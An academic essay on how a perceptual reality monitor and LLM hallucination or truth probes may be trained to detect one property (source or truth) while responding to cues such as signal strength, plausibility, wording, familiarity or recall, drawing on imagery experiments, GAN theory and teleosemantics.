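The yellow disc is on the screen and is producing the signal, so rejecting the signal is a mistake on the source and accuracy readings. On the reliability reading, the rejection might be correct, because signals that behave like this usually do not come from objects. Michel describes these displays as ways to "trick" the discriminator, which suggests that he regards the rejection as a mistake. The comparison with a scotoma also shows that tracking a signal's "source" has to mean separating the scene before the eyes from everything else, including the eye. Light helps to produce the shadow of a blood vessel on the retina, so the shadow does not come from inside the brain, but it is not part of the scene either.

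Mental imagery is a harder case for all three readings. Some defenders of PRM hold that the monitor gives conscious images a favourable tag too, and that people only afterwards override the impression that what they picture is real. If so, when someone sitting in an office consciously pictures a beach, the monitor has given the wrong tag, whether the tag concerns source, reliability or accuracy. Such errors would be extremely common, at least among people with vivid imagery. How people tell images from faint perceptions therefore matters directly to the theory.

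### Imagining a faint grating

The oldest evidence comes from Perky, who in 1910 showed people dimly lit images of objects while they described the same kind of object. Gershman's *The Generative Adversarial Brain* (2019) recounts that the participants mistook the real images for imagined ones. Later researchers confirmed that the effect depends on faintness. People correctly attribute the image to perception once it becomes stronger, according to the 2022 review by Dijkstra and colleagues.

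More recent experiments found the opposite mistake. *Sensory intermixing of mental imagery and perception* (Dijkstra, 2021) reported a series of online experiments in which people tried to detect a stimulus while imagining either the same content or something else. Across the experiments, imagining the same content made them more likely to report that the stimulus was present. When they reported it, they also tended to describe their imagery as more vivid.

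The brain might keep such signals apart in two obvious ways. It could use the person's intention to imagine, and discount whatever signal that intention produced. Or, since imagined signals are usually weaker, it could treat a signal as real if it is strong enough. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested these possibilities by having people imagine and detect faint gratings (patterns of parallel stripes). Each participant completed only one critical trial, because people in an ordinary experiment with hundreds of trials quickly learn that real stimuli sometimes appear, and this could change how they interpret a faint pattern.

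Dijkstra and Fleming combined the single-trial results with computational modelling and brain imaging. They concluded that imagined and perceived signals mix in the brain, and that people judge a pattern to be real when the mixture is strong enough to cross a "reality threshold".

A simple model shows how this works. Let *e* be the strength of the signal from a real grating, *i* the strength of the imagined signal and *n* random noise. The combined strength is

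*x* = *e* + *i* + *n*,

and the person judges the grating to be real if *x* is greater than a threshold *θ*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the noise follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that *θ* is 1.5. A real grating contributes 1 and imagining a matching one contributes 0.8. The model then gives the following chances that a person will judge the grating to be real.

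| | Not imagining | Imagining a matching grating |
|---|---|---|
| **No grating** | 7% | 24% |
| **Faint grating** | 31% | 62% |

If the brain discounted the imagined signal completely, the two columns would be identical. On the threshold account, imagination raises the chance of a "real" judgement in both rows, as in Dijkstra's earlier experiments. The model can also produce Perky's mistake. When a faint grating is present and the person imagines a matching one, the combined signal falls below the threshold 38% of the time, and the person attributes all of it to imagination, including the part that came from the screen.

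The simplest version of the model doesn't explain one older result. Gershman notes that Segal and Fusella found imagery made people less able to tell trials with a stimulus from trials without one. Psychologists measure this ability, called sensitivity, with *d*′, the distance between the average signals on the two kinds of trial divided by the standard deviation of the noise. A constant imagined signal raises both averages equally, so *d*′ remains at 1. But imagery probably varies in strength from one trial to the next. If its standard deviation were 0.75, the total standard deviation would rise to √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25, and *d*′ would fall to 0.8.

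### What a reality threshold would mean for the theory

A mechanism that has only the total *x* cannot determine the source of a signal, because a grating of strength 2.5 with no imagery produces the same total as a grating of strength 1 with imagery of strength 1.5. With strong enough imagery, the mechanism would also accept as real a pattern that was not there. In the model, it accepts imagery of strength 2.5 as real 84% of the time when the screen is blank, far more often than it accepts a faint grating without imagery.

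The monitor may still track source, even if it does so by using signal strength. Signals from the scene are normally stronger than imagined ones, so strength is evidence of source, and a mechanism can have the function of identifying sources even if its evidence is sometimes misleading. The threshold does not favour the accuracy reading either. On trials without a grating, a judgement of "real" is wrong about both the source and what is on the screen, so these trials cannot separate the two readings.

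Trials that combine a real grating with matching imagery are more informative. In the illustrative model, imagery raises correct "real" judgements from 31% to 62%, so about half of them would not have occurred without the imagery. These extra judgements are successes on the accuracy reading, because a grating is there, but they are partly luck on the source reading, because the screen contributed to the signal but the person's own imagination took it over the threshold. Neither of Michel's sample tags describes a signal with mixed origins.

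People do not seem to notice when this happens. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, added confidence ratings to a similar detection task to test whether people have insight into these errors. The ratings did not separate imagined signals from real ones, as one would expect if confidence depended on the same combined signal as the judgement itself. This also suggests that being asked to reflect does not give people a second, better source monitor, at least for faint patterns in the laboratory. In other situations, people can know that something is unreal even while it looks real to them, as in a lucid dream.

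In *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (2025), Nakamura and Lau discuss a follow-up brain imaging study by Dijkstra and colleagues, published in the same issue of *Neuron*. As they describe it, deciding whether a stimulus is present or only imagined depends on signals in the fusiform gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain that helps process visual form, and higher brain regions monitor those signals. This matches the two-level structure that PRM proposes. However, the higher regions could be monitoring the strength of the fusiform signal, its source, or both, and a rival theory to PRM only requires them to monitor strength.

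That rival is Fleming's higher-order state space theory (HOSS). In *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025) distinguish the two theories by the number of dimensions in the higher-order representation. In HOSS it has one, the strength of the first-order signal, and the content becomes conscious when the estimated strength passes a threshold. In PRM it has two, the signal's strength and whether it reflects reality or imagination. The threshold account of the grating experiments appears to fit HOSS better, since it produces judgements of reality without a separate record of source.

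Strength alone is unlikely to be enough outside the laboratory. The 2022 review by Dijkstra and colleagues points out that people with hyperphantasia (extremely vivid imagery) still experience their images as imagined, and that people can correctly attribute very weak visual experiences to the outside world. *Imagery*, a 2026 paper on how images and percepts interfere with each other, likewise argues that vividness can't be the only criterion, because people can vividly imagine impossible objects and can often move their images around at will. The paper therefore uses "strength" for a combination of vividness, plausibility, fidelity, controllability and anything else that helps to separate images from reality. This definition makes the threshold account more plausible but also much closer to PRM, because a score that includes whether the person can control the image already contains information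 about its source.

A fair test would compare signals that are equally vivid but have different sources. Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues (2026), in *How does your brain know what's real?*, have taken a first step as part of an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of competing theories agree on how to test them. They analysed two existing brain-imaging datasets in which people saw and imagined objects, and used machine learning to align the activity patterns from the two conditions. They looked for regions where the alignment made the overall patterns more similar without making the object easier to identify, since such regions might represent whether something is real regardless of what it is. The candidate regions were the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the dorsal parietal cortex and the left ventral occipital cortex.

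The researchers present this only as preparation for testing whether a source signal exists independently of vividness. Finding one would support PRM over HOSS and count in favour of the source reading. To rule out the accuracy reading as well, researchers would need to include people who imagine an object that is present but out of sight.

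## How a monitor trained on one property can respond to another

In the grating experiments, people seem to judge whether a pattern is real by how strong the signal is, although the purpose of the judgement may be to establish where the signal came from. Their monitor may therefore "track" strength in one sense of the word and source in another.

### Target, cue and content

A monitor's target is the property that selection or training shaped it to detect. Its cue is the evidence it responds to, and its content is what its tag means. A smoke alarm's target is fire, because that is what it was designed to detect. Its cue is particles in the air, and its content is "there is a fire". When burnt toast sets off the alarm without a fire, the alarm is wrong. If its content were "there are particles in the air", it would be right.

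The same division applies to PRM's monitor. According to Michel, the discriminator's main function is to keep out internally generated signals, so its target is a signal's source. The signal-to-noise ratio is a cue, and his two sample tags are attempts to put the content into words.

Here, "target" always means the property that a monitor has been shaped to detect. Philosophers sometimes use the word for the thing that a representation is aimed at on a particular occasion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. In that sense, the target is the paper and the content is "cat".

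### Training on source labels

Generative adversarial networks show how the property a monitor is trained to detect can differ from the cue it responds to. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator turns random numbers into artificial samples, such as images. The discriminator receives one sample, *x*, and outputs *D*(*x*), its estimate of the probability that *x* came from the real data.

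In each round of training, the program draws equal numbers of real and generated samples. It adjusts the discriminator to increase log *D*(*x*) on the real samples and log(1 − *D*(*x*)) on the generated ones, and it adjusts the generator to produce samples that the discriminator will score as real. The labels record only which samples came from the generator, so the discriminator is trained to identify a sample's source. But its only evidence is the sample itself, so it must give two identical samples the same score even if one is real and the other is generated.

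The best possible score follows from a short calculation. If *x* has probability *p*_world(*x*) among real samples and *p*_generated(*x*) among generated ones, it contributes

*p*_world(*x*) log *D*(*x*) + *p*_generated(*x*) log(1 − *D*(*x*))

to the quantity that training maximises. Setting the derivative with respect to *D*(*x*) to zero gives *p*_world(*x*)/*D*(*x*) = *p*_generated(*x*)/(1 − *D*(*x*)), and therefore

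*D*(*x*) = *p*_world(*x*) / (*p*_world(*x*) + *p*_generated(*x*)).

This is the probability that Bayes' rule gives when a sample is equally likely to be real or generated before anyone looks at it.

### A coffee cup and an elephant

Gershman proposed a discriminator of this general kind as a model of reality monitoring. Suppose that someone is sitting in an office and that the monitor receives only the content of each visual signal. A coffee cup has a probability of 0.6 among signals from the scene and 0.2 among imagined ones. For an elephant, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.19. These numbers are invented, but they give the following scores:

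- cup: 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75
- elephant: 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.19) = 0.05

The cup scores 0.75 even when the person is only imagining it, and the elephant scores 0.05 even when a real one has walked into the office. Out of 1,000 signals from the scene and 1,000 imagined ones, a monitor that accepts anything above 0.5 would accept 200 imagined cups and reject 10 real elephants. Although the monitor was trained to identify a signal's source, it responds to how plausible the content is. It also doesn't respond to whether the content is true on a particular occasion, since an imagined cup gets the same score whether or not there is a cup on the desk.

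Plausibility here means how frequent a signal is among signals from the scene compared with how frequent it is among imagined ones. A particular crack in the ceiling might have a probability of only 0.001 among signals from the scene, but it scores 0.91 if its probability among imagined signals is 0.0001. The scores also depend on training the monitor with equal numbers of signals from each source, and a brain need not receive equal numbers. If nine out of ten signals reaching the monitor came from the scene, the cup's score would rise to 0.96 and the elephant's to 0.32.

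A monitor that relies on content alone does worse as the generator gets better. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that if the generator reproduces the real data exactly, the best score is 1/2 for every sample. The labels still record source, so the target has not changed, but the samples no longer contain any evidence about it. A person who imagined each thing exactly as often as they saw it would need a cue other than content to tell imagining from seeing.

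### Adding a cue to source

Signal strength could provide that cue, because signals from the scene tend to be stronger than imagined ones. The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that a signal came from the scene divided by the probability that it did not. If *s* is the signal's strength, then

odds = [*p*_world(*x*) / *p*_generated(*x*)] × [*p*(*s* | world) / *p*(*s* | generated)].

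The second bracket is a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1/4 means that strength *s* is a quarter as probable for a signal from the scene as for an imagined one. For the cup, the odds from content alone are 0.6/0.2 = 3. A weak signal with a ratio of 1/4 reduces them to 0.75, which gives a score of 0.75/1.75, or 0.43. For the elephant, the odds from content alone are 1/19. A strong signal with a ratio of 40 raises them to about 2.1, which gives a score of 0.68.

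| | Content alone | Weak signal (1/4) | Strong signal (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coffee cup** | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| **Elephant** | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.68 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor now rejects the faintly imagined cup and accepts the vivid elephant in the office. Using signal strength has brought its responses closer to its target, but it still makes mistakes because a real cup in dim light can also produce a weak signal.

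Multiplying the two ratios assumes that strength and content are independent once the source is known, so that real elephants produce strong signals as often as real cups do, and imagined elephants are no more vivid than imagined cups. This may be false for someone who finds elephants unusually easy to picture. If a strong elephant signal were only four times as probable from the scene as from imagination, the odds would be 4/19 and the score 0.17. A monitor that kept using the ratio of 40 would then accept imagined elephants far too often.

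*The Generative Adversarial Brain* suggests that a good discriminator could use the same cues that help people tell memories of perceived events from memories of imagined ones. Unlike the discriminator in the basic design, Gershman's receives sensory data paired with an interpretation of their causes. The system infers the interpretation from real data, but for simulated data it starts with an interpretation and generates data to fit it.

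Some proposed cues are less closely related to source. Kawato and Cortese (2021), in *From internal models toward metacognitive AI*, describe a model, partly inspired by PRM, in which each level of the visual system compares a prediction from above with an estimate from incoming signals. A network in the prefrontal cortex uses the mismatch and errors in predicting reward to select which parts of the system to rely on. A mismatch can arise because the brain has learned a poor model, or because the part is irrelevant to the current situation, as when an animal in total darkness has to identify a predator by smell. A small mismatch is therefore evidence that the brain is representing the world well, so the mismatch is at least as closely related to accuracy as to source.

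### When truth and source coincide

Suppose an engineer trains another monitor on the same signals with truth labels. Assume that signals from the scene are always correct, and that a fraction *h* of the imagined signals with a given content happen to match the scene, whatever their strength. If *D* is the best score for source, the best score for truth is

*T* = *D* + (1 − *D*)*h*.

For a cup that people imagine correctly half the time, *h* is 0.5. The score from content alone rises from 0.75 to 0.88, and the score for a weak signal rises from 0.43 to 0.71. But if imagined signals never match the scene, *h* is 0 and *T* equals *D* for every signal. The truth and source labels are then the same, so engineers with different aims would produce the same monitor, and testing its responses could not reveal which aim its engineers had.

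The brain's reality monitor may have developed under conditions where causal provenance and correctness usually coincided. People mostly imagine things that are not in front of them, so signals from the scene were usually correct and imagined ones usually were not. If the monitor's responses fit both properties, something other than those responses has to determine whether its tag means "this comes from the scene" or "this is true".

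### Covariation

One family of theories ties a representation's content to whatever regularly accompanies it. In the crudest version, a representation means whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of the crumpled paper to explain why this fails. If paper can cause someone's CAT representation, then CAT means "cat or crumpled paper", and the person who took the paper for a cat was not mistaken. In the same way, if vivid images sometimes cause a favourable tag, the tag would mean "from the scene or vividly imagined", and a vivid image could never fool the monitor.

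Dretske's more careful notion is indication. A state indicates a condition if, given suitable background conditions, the probability of the condition when the state occurs is 1. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor as long as nothing else rings it, but not in a neighbourhood where squirrels have learned to ring doorbells. The content-only monitor does not indicate source, because a quarter of the cups it accepts are imaginary. A defender could make "nobody is imagining anything" one of the background conditions. The tag would then indicate source, but it would also indicate truth.

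Under a relaxed standard, a favourable tag accompanies truth more often than source, even though the training labels were entirely about source. Of the 800 cup signals that the content-only monitor accepts, 600 (75%) come from the scene. If half of the 200 imagined cups match a real one, 700 (87.5%) of the signals are true. As long as signals from the scene are correct, the tag will always accompany truth at least as often as source, because the true signals include every signal from the scene plus any imagined ones that happen to match. A vaguer property such as "something is true" would accompany the tag even more often, which suggests that covariation alone is a poor guide to content.

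### Function and selection

Function-based theories, also called teleosemantics, take a thing's history into account. On the usual account, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that led selection to favour them. A heart too damaged to pump blood can still have the function of pumping it. Likewise, a monitor can have the function of detecting source even when it makes a mistake, so these theories allow for error, which the crude causal theory did not.

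The standard objection is that history cannot determine which of two properties a mechanism detects if the two always occurred together. Frogs snap at anything small, dark and moving. Fodor argued that if such things were reliably flies in the frog's natural habitat, one could equally well describe the function of its visual mechanism as detecting flies or as detecting small, dark, moving things. By the same reasoning, a history in which truth and source always coincided could not make the monitor's tag mean one rather than the other.

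Defenders usually reply that "selection for" is a causal notion. Hearts make a thumping noise when they pump, but selection favoured them for pumping, because only the pumping helped animals survive. This reply works well for a generative adversarial network. The training program adjusts the discriminator according to where each sample came from and never checks whether the sample is true, so truth would play no part in training even if every real sample were true and every generated sample false.

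Evolution does not use labels, however, and it can favour a mechanism for a whole chain of effects. Neander's example is a gene that changed the shape of an antelope's haemoglobin. This increased oxygen uptake, which let the antelope reach higher ground and richer pasture, improving its health and its chances of reproducing. Every step contributed to selection for the gene. A reality monitor may have been selected for a similar chain of effects, in which keeping images out of the belief system makes beliefs more accurate and actions more successful. Sorting by source and producing true beliefs would then both have contributed to selection, and neither would be a side effect like the thumping of the heart.

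Neander herself looks for the step to which the mechanism responds. She holds that the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, because the nutritional value of prey never caused the state and selection could not have favoured a sensitivity that frogs did not have. Applied to the monitor, her theory favours the view that it tracks source rather than truth. A scene that produces a signal affects the signal's strength and therefore the tag, whereas a real cup that happens to match an imagined one has no effect on the tag.

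Under Neander's theory, if a system responds to a nearer cause as a means of responding to a more distant one, and not the other way round, its state represents the distant one. The monitor responds to a signal's strength as a means of responding to its source, so the tag represents the source and doesn't just mean "this signal is strong". Neander designed the theory for sensory representations, however, so it applies less obviously to a tag that describes another representation.

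Millikan looks instead at the systems that use a representation, which she calls its consumers. On her view, a representation's content is the condition that had to hold for its consumers to do what they were selected for. The frog's visual state means "frog food" because snapping fed the frog only when there was food where it snapped. If the tag's consumer is the belief system, the condition appears to be truth. An ancestor who believed there was fruit on a branch benefited if the fruit was there, even if the belief came from a mental image that happened to be right.

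The answer changes if a learning system uses the tag. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* predicts that an impaired discriminator should distort learning, because the brain would treat imagined stimuli as real data. Someone who estimates how common fruit is from the signals the monitor accepts would count their own expectation as new evidence, which would mislead them even when the expectation was right. Learning therefore needs the tag to indicate a signal's source.

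Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory on the grounds that what a mechanism responds to can differ from why it is useful. He imagines colour-blind creatures, the kimu, some of which inherit a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy the sensation and climb a hill each morning to see red things, which keeps them away from predators called snorf that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan's theory implies that the state represents the absence of snorf, and she accepts this. Pietroski replies that the kimu would happily join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them, so it is more natural to think that the state represents red. A critic could make the same objection to the claim that the monitor's tag represents truth. True beliefs may explain why the monitor was useful without being what the tag represents.

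Shea has proposed adding a requirement about information to the appeal to functions. This may help to exclude contents about which a representation carries no information. But the tag carried information about both truth and source where the two coincided.

The indeterminacy objection still has no settled answer. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, it has played a leading role in persuading people that naturalistic explanations of content might be doomed. The philosopher Karl Bergman argues that defenders of such explanations should seriously consider accepting the indeterminacy. He compares it with vagueness and holds that some representations may have indeterminate contents without beliefs and desires being indeterminate in the same way. On this view, a person could have a definite belief that a cup is on the desk even if it was indeterminate whether the tag that led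 to the belief was about source or truth.

### Downstream use

The content of a tag might also depend on what the rest of the system does with it now, whatever its history. Papineau's theory of belief, although it also relies on selection, suggests how this could work. If a desire for food and a certain belief together send someone to the fridge, the belief means "there is food in the fridge", because that must be true for the trip to satisfy the desire. A favourable tag on a cup signal leads someone to reach for the cup, and reaching succeeds if a cup is there, so this use requires only that the signal be true.

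Michel writes that, under PRM, a person with a favourably tagged red-dot signal also represents that they are currently seeing a red dot, rather than imagining or expecting one. That representation is correct only if the signal has the right source, so a tag that meant only "there really is a red dot" would not justify it.

When an image of a cup on the desk gets an unfavourable tag, the person who pictured it forms no perceptual belief about the cup, and doesn't conclude that there isn't one. Michel's robot treats signals that its discriminator classes as unreliable in the same way. This is hard to explain if the tag concerns accuracy, because the belief system could then take the content to be false and conclude that there is no cup. It makes sense if the tag concerns reliability, or if it concerns source, since an internally generated image may or may not be correct.

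### Misfires and different targets

Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards the low-oxygen sediment they need to survive. If someone holds a bar magnet near them, they swim up and die. Dretske wondered whether this shows a mistake. The magnets have misfired if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but they have worked correctly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

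Whether a monitor's response is a mistake can depend on which property the monitor is meant to track. Suppose it gives a favourable tag to an imagined cup that matches a real one. That is a mistake if the monitor is meant to track source, but correct if it is meant to track truth. Peters and Azimi Asrari say that PRM's monitor fails when it tags internally generated noise as real, causing a hallucination. They make no exception for noise that happens to match the scene, so they would count the cup's tag as a mistake.

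Many of the failures that PRM's defenders discuss fit both descriptions. For example, when added noise in the visual cortex makes people less accurate but more confident, the monitor is accepting signals that are both internally generated and often wrong. A frog with a damaged thalamus also makes errors that fit both descriptions, since it may try to catch its own limbs, which are neither food nor small, dark and moving.

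Further learning would provide a better test. If someone's images of cups matched real cups 90% of the time over a long period, a source-targeted monitor would keep its score of 0.43 for a weak cup signal, since matching the scene does not change where an image came from. A truth-targeted monitor would raise its score to 0.94 and begin to accept such images.

An everyday example that Gershman borrows from Ramachandran and Hirstein comes close to this test. In a room with patterned wallpaper, people seem to see the pattern clearly at the edge of their vision, where their eyes register little detail. They do not seem to see it behind their heads, although they may be just as sure that it continues there. A truth-targeted monitor with years of experience in rooms should have learned to accept the pattern behind the head, because that expectation is nearly always right. The discriminator formula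 scores the pattern there 0, because no signal from the eyes ever shows what is behind the head. But this is weak evidence for a source target, because the visual system may never generate a detailed signal for that region, in which case the monitor would have nothing to accept or reject.

Peripheral vision seems to support the opposite conclusion. The brain fills in some of the detail there, and the monitor apparently accepts it. That is an error if the monitor targets source, but usually a success if it targets truth. Given a better cue to source and time to learn from it, a monitor that targets source should come to reject the added detail, whereas one that targets truth would keep accepting it as long as it matched the actual scene.

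## What factuality classifiers are trained on and what they respond to

Engineers determine what a hallucination detector is trained to detect when they label its training data. They once used the label "hallucinated" mainly for text that added information not found in its source, but now they often use it for text that is false.

### How "hallucination" came to mean "false"

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* traces the term to machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any part of a summary that the document does not support, even if it is correct. They also distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which a reader cannot check against it. Once models began answering questions without any document, people also used the word for fluent text that is wrong.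 Many later papers kept the word "source" but broadened it to include knowledge bases and general world knowledge, which leaves little difference between an unsourced claim and a false one.

The paper proposes one definition to cover all these uses. An evaluator specifies a reference world *W*, which can be a document, a database, a simulator or the real world. The evaluator also says which part of *W* bears on the input *x*, and which information wins when two sources conflict. These choices fix a function *T* that marks every claim *c* in an output as true, false or unknown. An output *y* hallucinates if and only if

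*T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim *c* in *y*.

Suppose a model reads a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where he lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, but not if it is the real world.

The definition requires evaluators to state what they are measuring, but it does not mention what produced a claim. A lucky guess about a Nobel Prize winner does not count as a hallucination. An unsupported claim whose truth is unknown does not count either, though it would have under the older usage in summarisation. Even when the reference world is a document, the label records whether the claim agrees with the document, not what produced the claim. *HalluWorld* (2026), a companion benchmark built on environments whose facts the evaluator controls completely,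 sorts errors into failures of perception, memory, causality and uncertainty. Those categories are closer to describing what caused an error, but the benchmark tests only what models state.

### How a truth probe is built

The reference world for most factuality classifiers is just a list of correct answers. To build a truth probe, a researcher usually grades a model's own answers against the list and records the model's activations at a chosen layer and position, often the last token (a word or word fragment). The researcher then fits the probe to some of the labelled activations and reports its AUROC on the rest.

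In a second design, the model reads statements that researchers have prepared. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, took 800 true and 800 false statements from an existing dataset and recorded the activations of Llama 3.3 70B at the end of each one. They put the activations on a common scale and fitted a logistic probe with a penalty on large weights. To choose a layer, they trained on all but one of the dataset's topics and tested on the topic left out. The approach goes back to Azaria and Mitchell, who in 2023 became the first to predict from hidden activations whether a statement is true, according to Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*

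Whether a probe is trained on prepared statements or on the model's own answers affects what it can learn about source. Prepared statements all reach the model through its input, so true and false ones have the same immediate source. When the model writes its own answers, the source can vary because it may recall one answer and guess another, but the labels don't record which it did.

Labels also depend on how answers are graded. Brzezinka had a language model grade what Bielik, an 11-billion-parameter Polish model, wrote about 42 famous athletes. The grader marked Bielik fully correct on 19 athletes under a strict instruction and on 33 under a more lenient one. Some answers failed the strict grading only because the length limit had cut them short. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) warns that rough automatic labels can create an apparent truth signal that persists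 even when researchers test whether it transfers to other data.

### Easier signals than truth

Training rewards a probe for using any difference that separates correct from incorrect answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) notes that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model's activations encode, and the two kinds of answer usually differ in simpler ways than whether they are true.

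Wording is the simplest feature a classifier can respond to instead of correctness. *PARALLAX* (2026) compares 22 detection methods, on twelve models of up to 72 billion parameters, with a control that receives only text. If the control performs as well as a detector that reads activations, the paper argues, the detector has picked up phrasing rather than hallucination. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* reports such a result for answers that models wrote themselves, where a baseline using ten features of the visible text matched or beat the probes.

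*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) evaluates simple probes on 25 models and reports AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.96 for Llama-3.1 8B across three benchmarks. These probes predict the labels well from activations, but showing that they use more than the text's wording would require comparing them with a text-only control.

One task in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* removes cues in the answer's wording. An ant follows compass directions across a grid, and a candidate answer gives its final position. The wrong candidates are right answers to other problems, and a control given only the candidate scored exactly 0.5. On short paths, which the models could partly work out, a probe reached 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the preference visible in the model's output. On long paths, the probe fell to 0.58. Activations can therefore carry some information about correctness that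 is not in the wording, though not much in this task.

Familiarity is a subtler shortcut. Brzezinka asked four Bielik models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, about famous people and places, obscure real ones and invented ones, and recorded their activations before they began to answer. A linear probe separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. Measures of how concentrated the activity was separated famous names from obscure real ones almost as well, which suggests that the activations reflect more than the oddness of invented names.

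The smallest model's activations distinguished famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, yet under strict grading the model was not fully correct about any famous athlete. Separating right from wrong answers about famous athletes was much harder. The best probe reached 0.93, but results varied so much between models and grading rules that Brzezinka calls this only suggestive. The familiarity signal had almost no effect on behaviour. In 2,520 answers about athletes, including invented ones, the models refused twice and hedged once. This is a single-author study of one model family with 42 names in each group, so the individual figures are less secure than the contrast between familiarity and correctness.

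Answers about familiar people are more often right, so detecting familiarity will help a truth probe on any dataset that includes both famous and obscure people. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) also found that when probes detect hallucinations, they can do so before the first answer token. In seven models, pushing the activations along the probe's direction corrected none of the hallucinations. The probe was apparently detecting a signal that accompanied hallucinations but did not control the answer.

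### Recall and truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, separated errors by how the model produced them. They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts each, asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Software compared the name or date in each answer with the reference, and a language model judged the answers that did not match. LLaMA got 3,506 right and 8,787 wrong.

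The researchers then tested whether each wrong answer depended on the person in the question. In a language model, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier words to later ones. If researchers block attention to the person's name, the model has to finish the sentence without drawing on what it has stored about that person. Let *P* be the model's probabilities for the next token before blocking and *Q* its probabilities afterwards. The researchers measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

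JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*), where *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*).

This is 0 if blocking changes nothing. If blocking turned an 80:20 preference between two answers into 20:80, it would be 0.28, using base-2 logarithms.

The cut-off was the average divergence for correct answers. Wrong answers above it are associated hallucinations, which come from something the model has learned about the person. If a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, for example, the strong link between the two probably caused the error. Wrong answers below the cut-off are unassociated hallucinations, such as giving Portland as the birthplace of an unknown Brenda Johnston. LLaMA produced 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations.

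At layer 25, the model's activations for associated errors overlapped almost completely with those for correct answers, while those for unassociated errors formed a separate cluster. Associated errors and correct answers also both tended to concern well-known people. For the people with the most Wikipedia page views, 52% of the answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. For those with the fewest, 94% were unassociated errors.

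Cheang and colleagues next trained probes to separate correct answers from each kind of error, using 1,000 examples of each class for training and 200 for testing. They also tested two signals that need no access to activations. The AUROCs for LLaMA were as follows.

| Signal | Correct answers v associated errors | Correct answers v unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Activations at the person's name** | 0.65 | 0.91 |
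| **Attention to the name** | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| **Activations at the last token** | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| **Probability of the answer** | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| **Wikipedia page views** | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral showed a similar pattern, with 0.63 and 0.92 for the last token. Page views depend on neither the model nor its answer, yet they separated unassociated errors from correct answers nearly as well as the best probe did. A detector could do well on this dataset by detecting that the person is obscure.

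Training the model to refuse questions gave a similar result. After learning to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It also refused 28% of questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it had not learned to tell these two groups apart. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that led to such errors.

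Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge rather than whether its answer is true. If so, these detectors are trained to identify truth but respond mainly to recall. The reverse happened with the coffee-cup monitor, which responded to plausibility although engineers had trained it on source.

Some of the contrast follows from the method. The researchers used attention to sort the errors, so a detector that reads attention was bound to detect unassociated errors more easily. They acknowledge this and rely on the activations at the name and at the last token as more independent evidence. The detectors also responded somewhat to truth. The 95% confidence interval for the last-token probe on associated errors ran from 0.66 to 0.72, clearly above chance.

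A larger gap is that Cheang and colleagues put all the correct answers into one class, "factual associations", without checking whether each depended on the person in the question. The cut-off was the average divergence for correct answers, so some correct answers fell below it unless they all had exactly the same divergence. Those below it would have counted as unassociated had they been wrong, and some may have been guesses that turned out to be right.

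Lucky guesses are probably rare here, since a stranger's date of birth or mother's name is hard to guess. The gap therefore may not have changed the AUROCs much, but it leaves the main conclusion untested on lucky guesses, which a detector that responds to recall should flag and one that responds to truth should accept. Researchers could apply the blocking test to the correct answers and compare the detector's scores on either side of the cut-off.

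### What a truth direction represents

Other researchers have found that a single linear probe can separate true statements from false ones on subjects as different as arithmetic and geography. They call the probe's weights a truth direction. Familiarity with particular names could hardly explain this result, so it appears to conflict with Cheang and colleagues' conclusion.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, describe the "truth" that models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. They propose that models learn this encoding because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false near false. In a corpus of annotated news articles, 2.09% of the event mentions were certainly false. If falsehoods were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false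 0.044% of the time, but the actual rate was about twice that. Detecting one false claim therefore helps a model predict the next. After reading that the moon landing was a hoax, for example, a model should raise the probability that the text will call the Earth flat.

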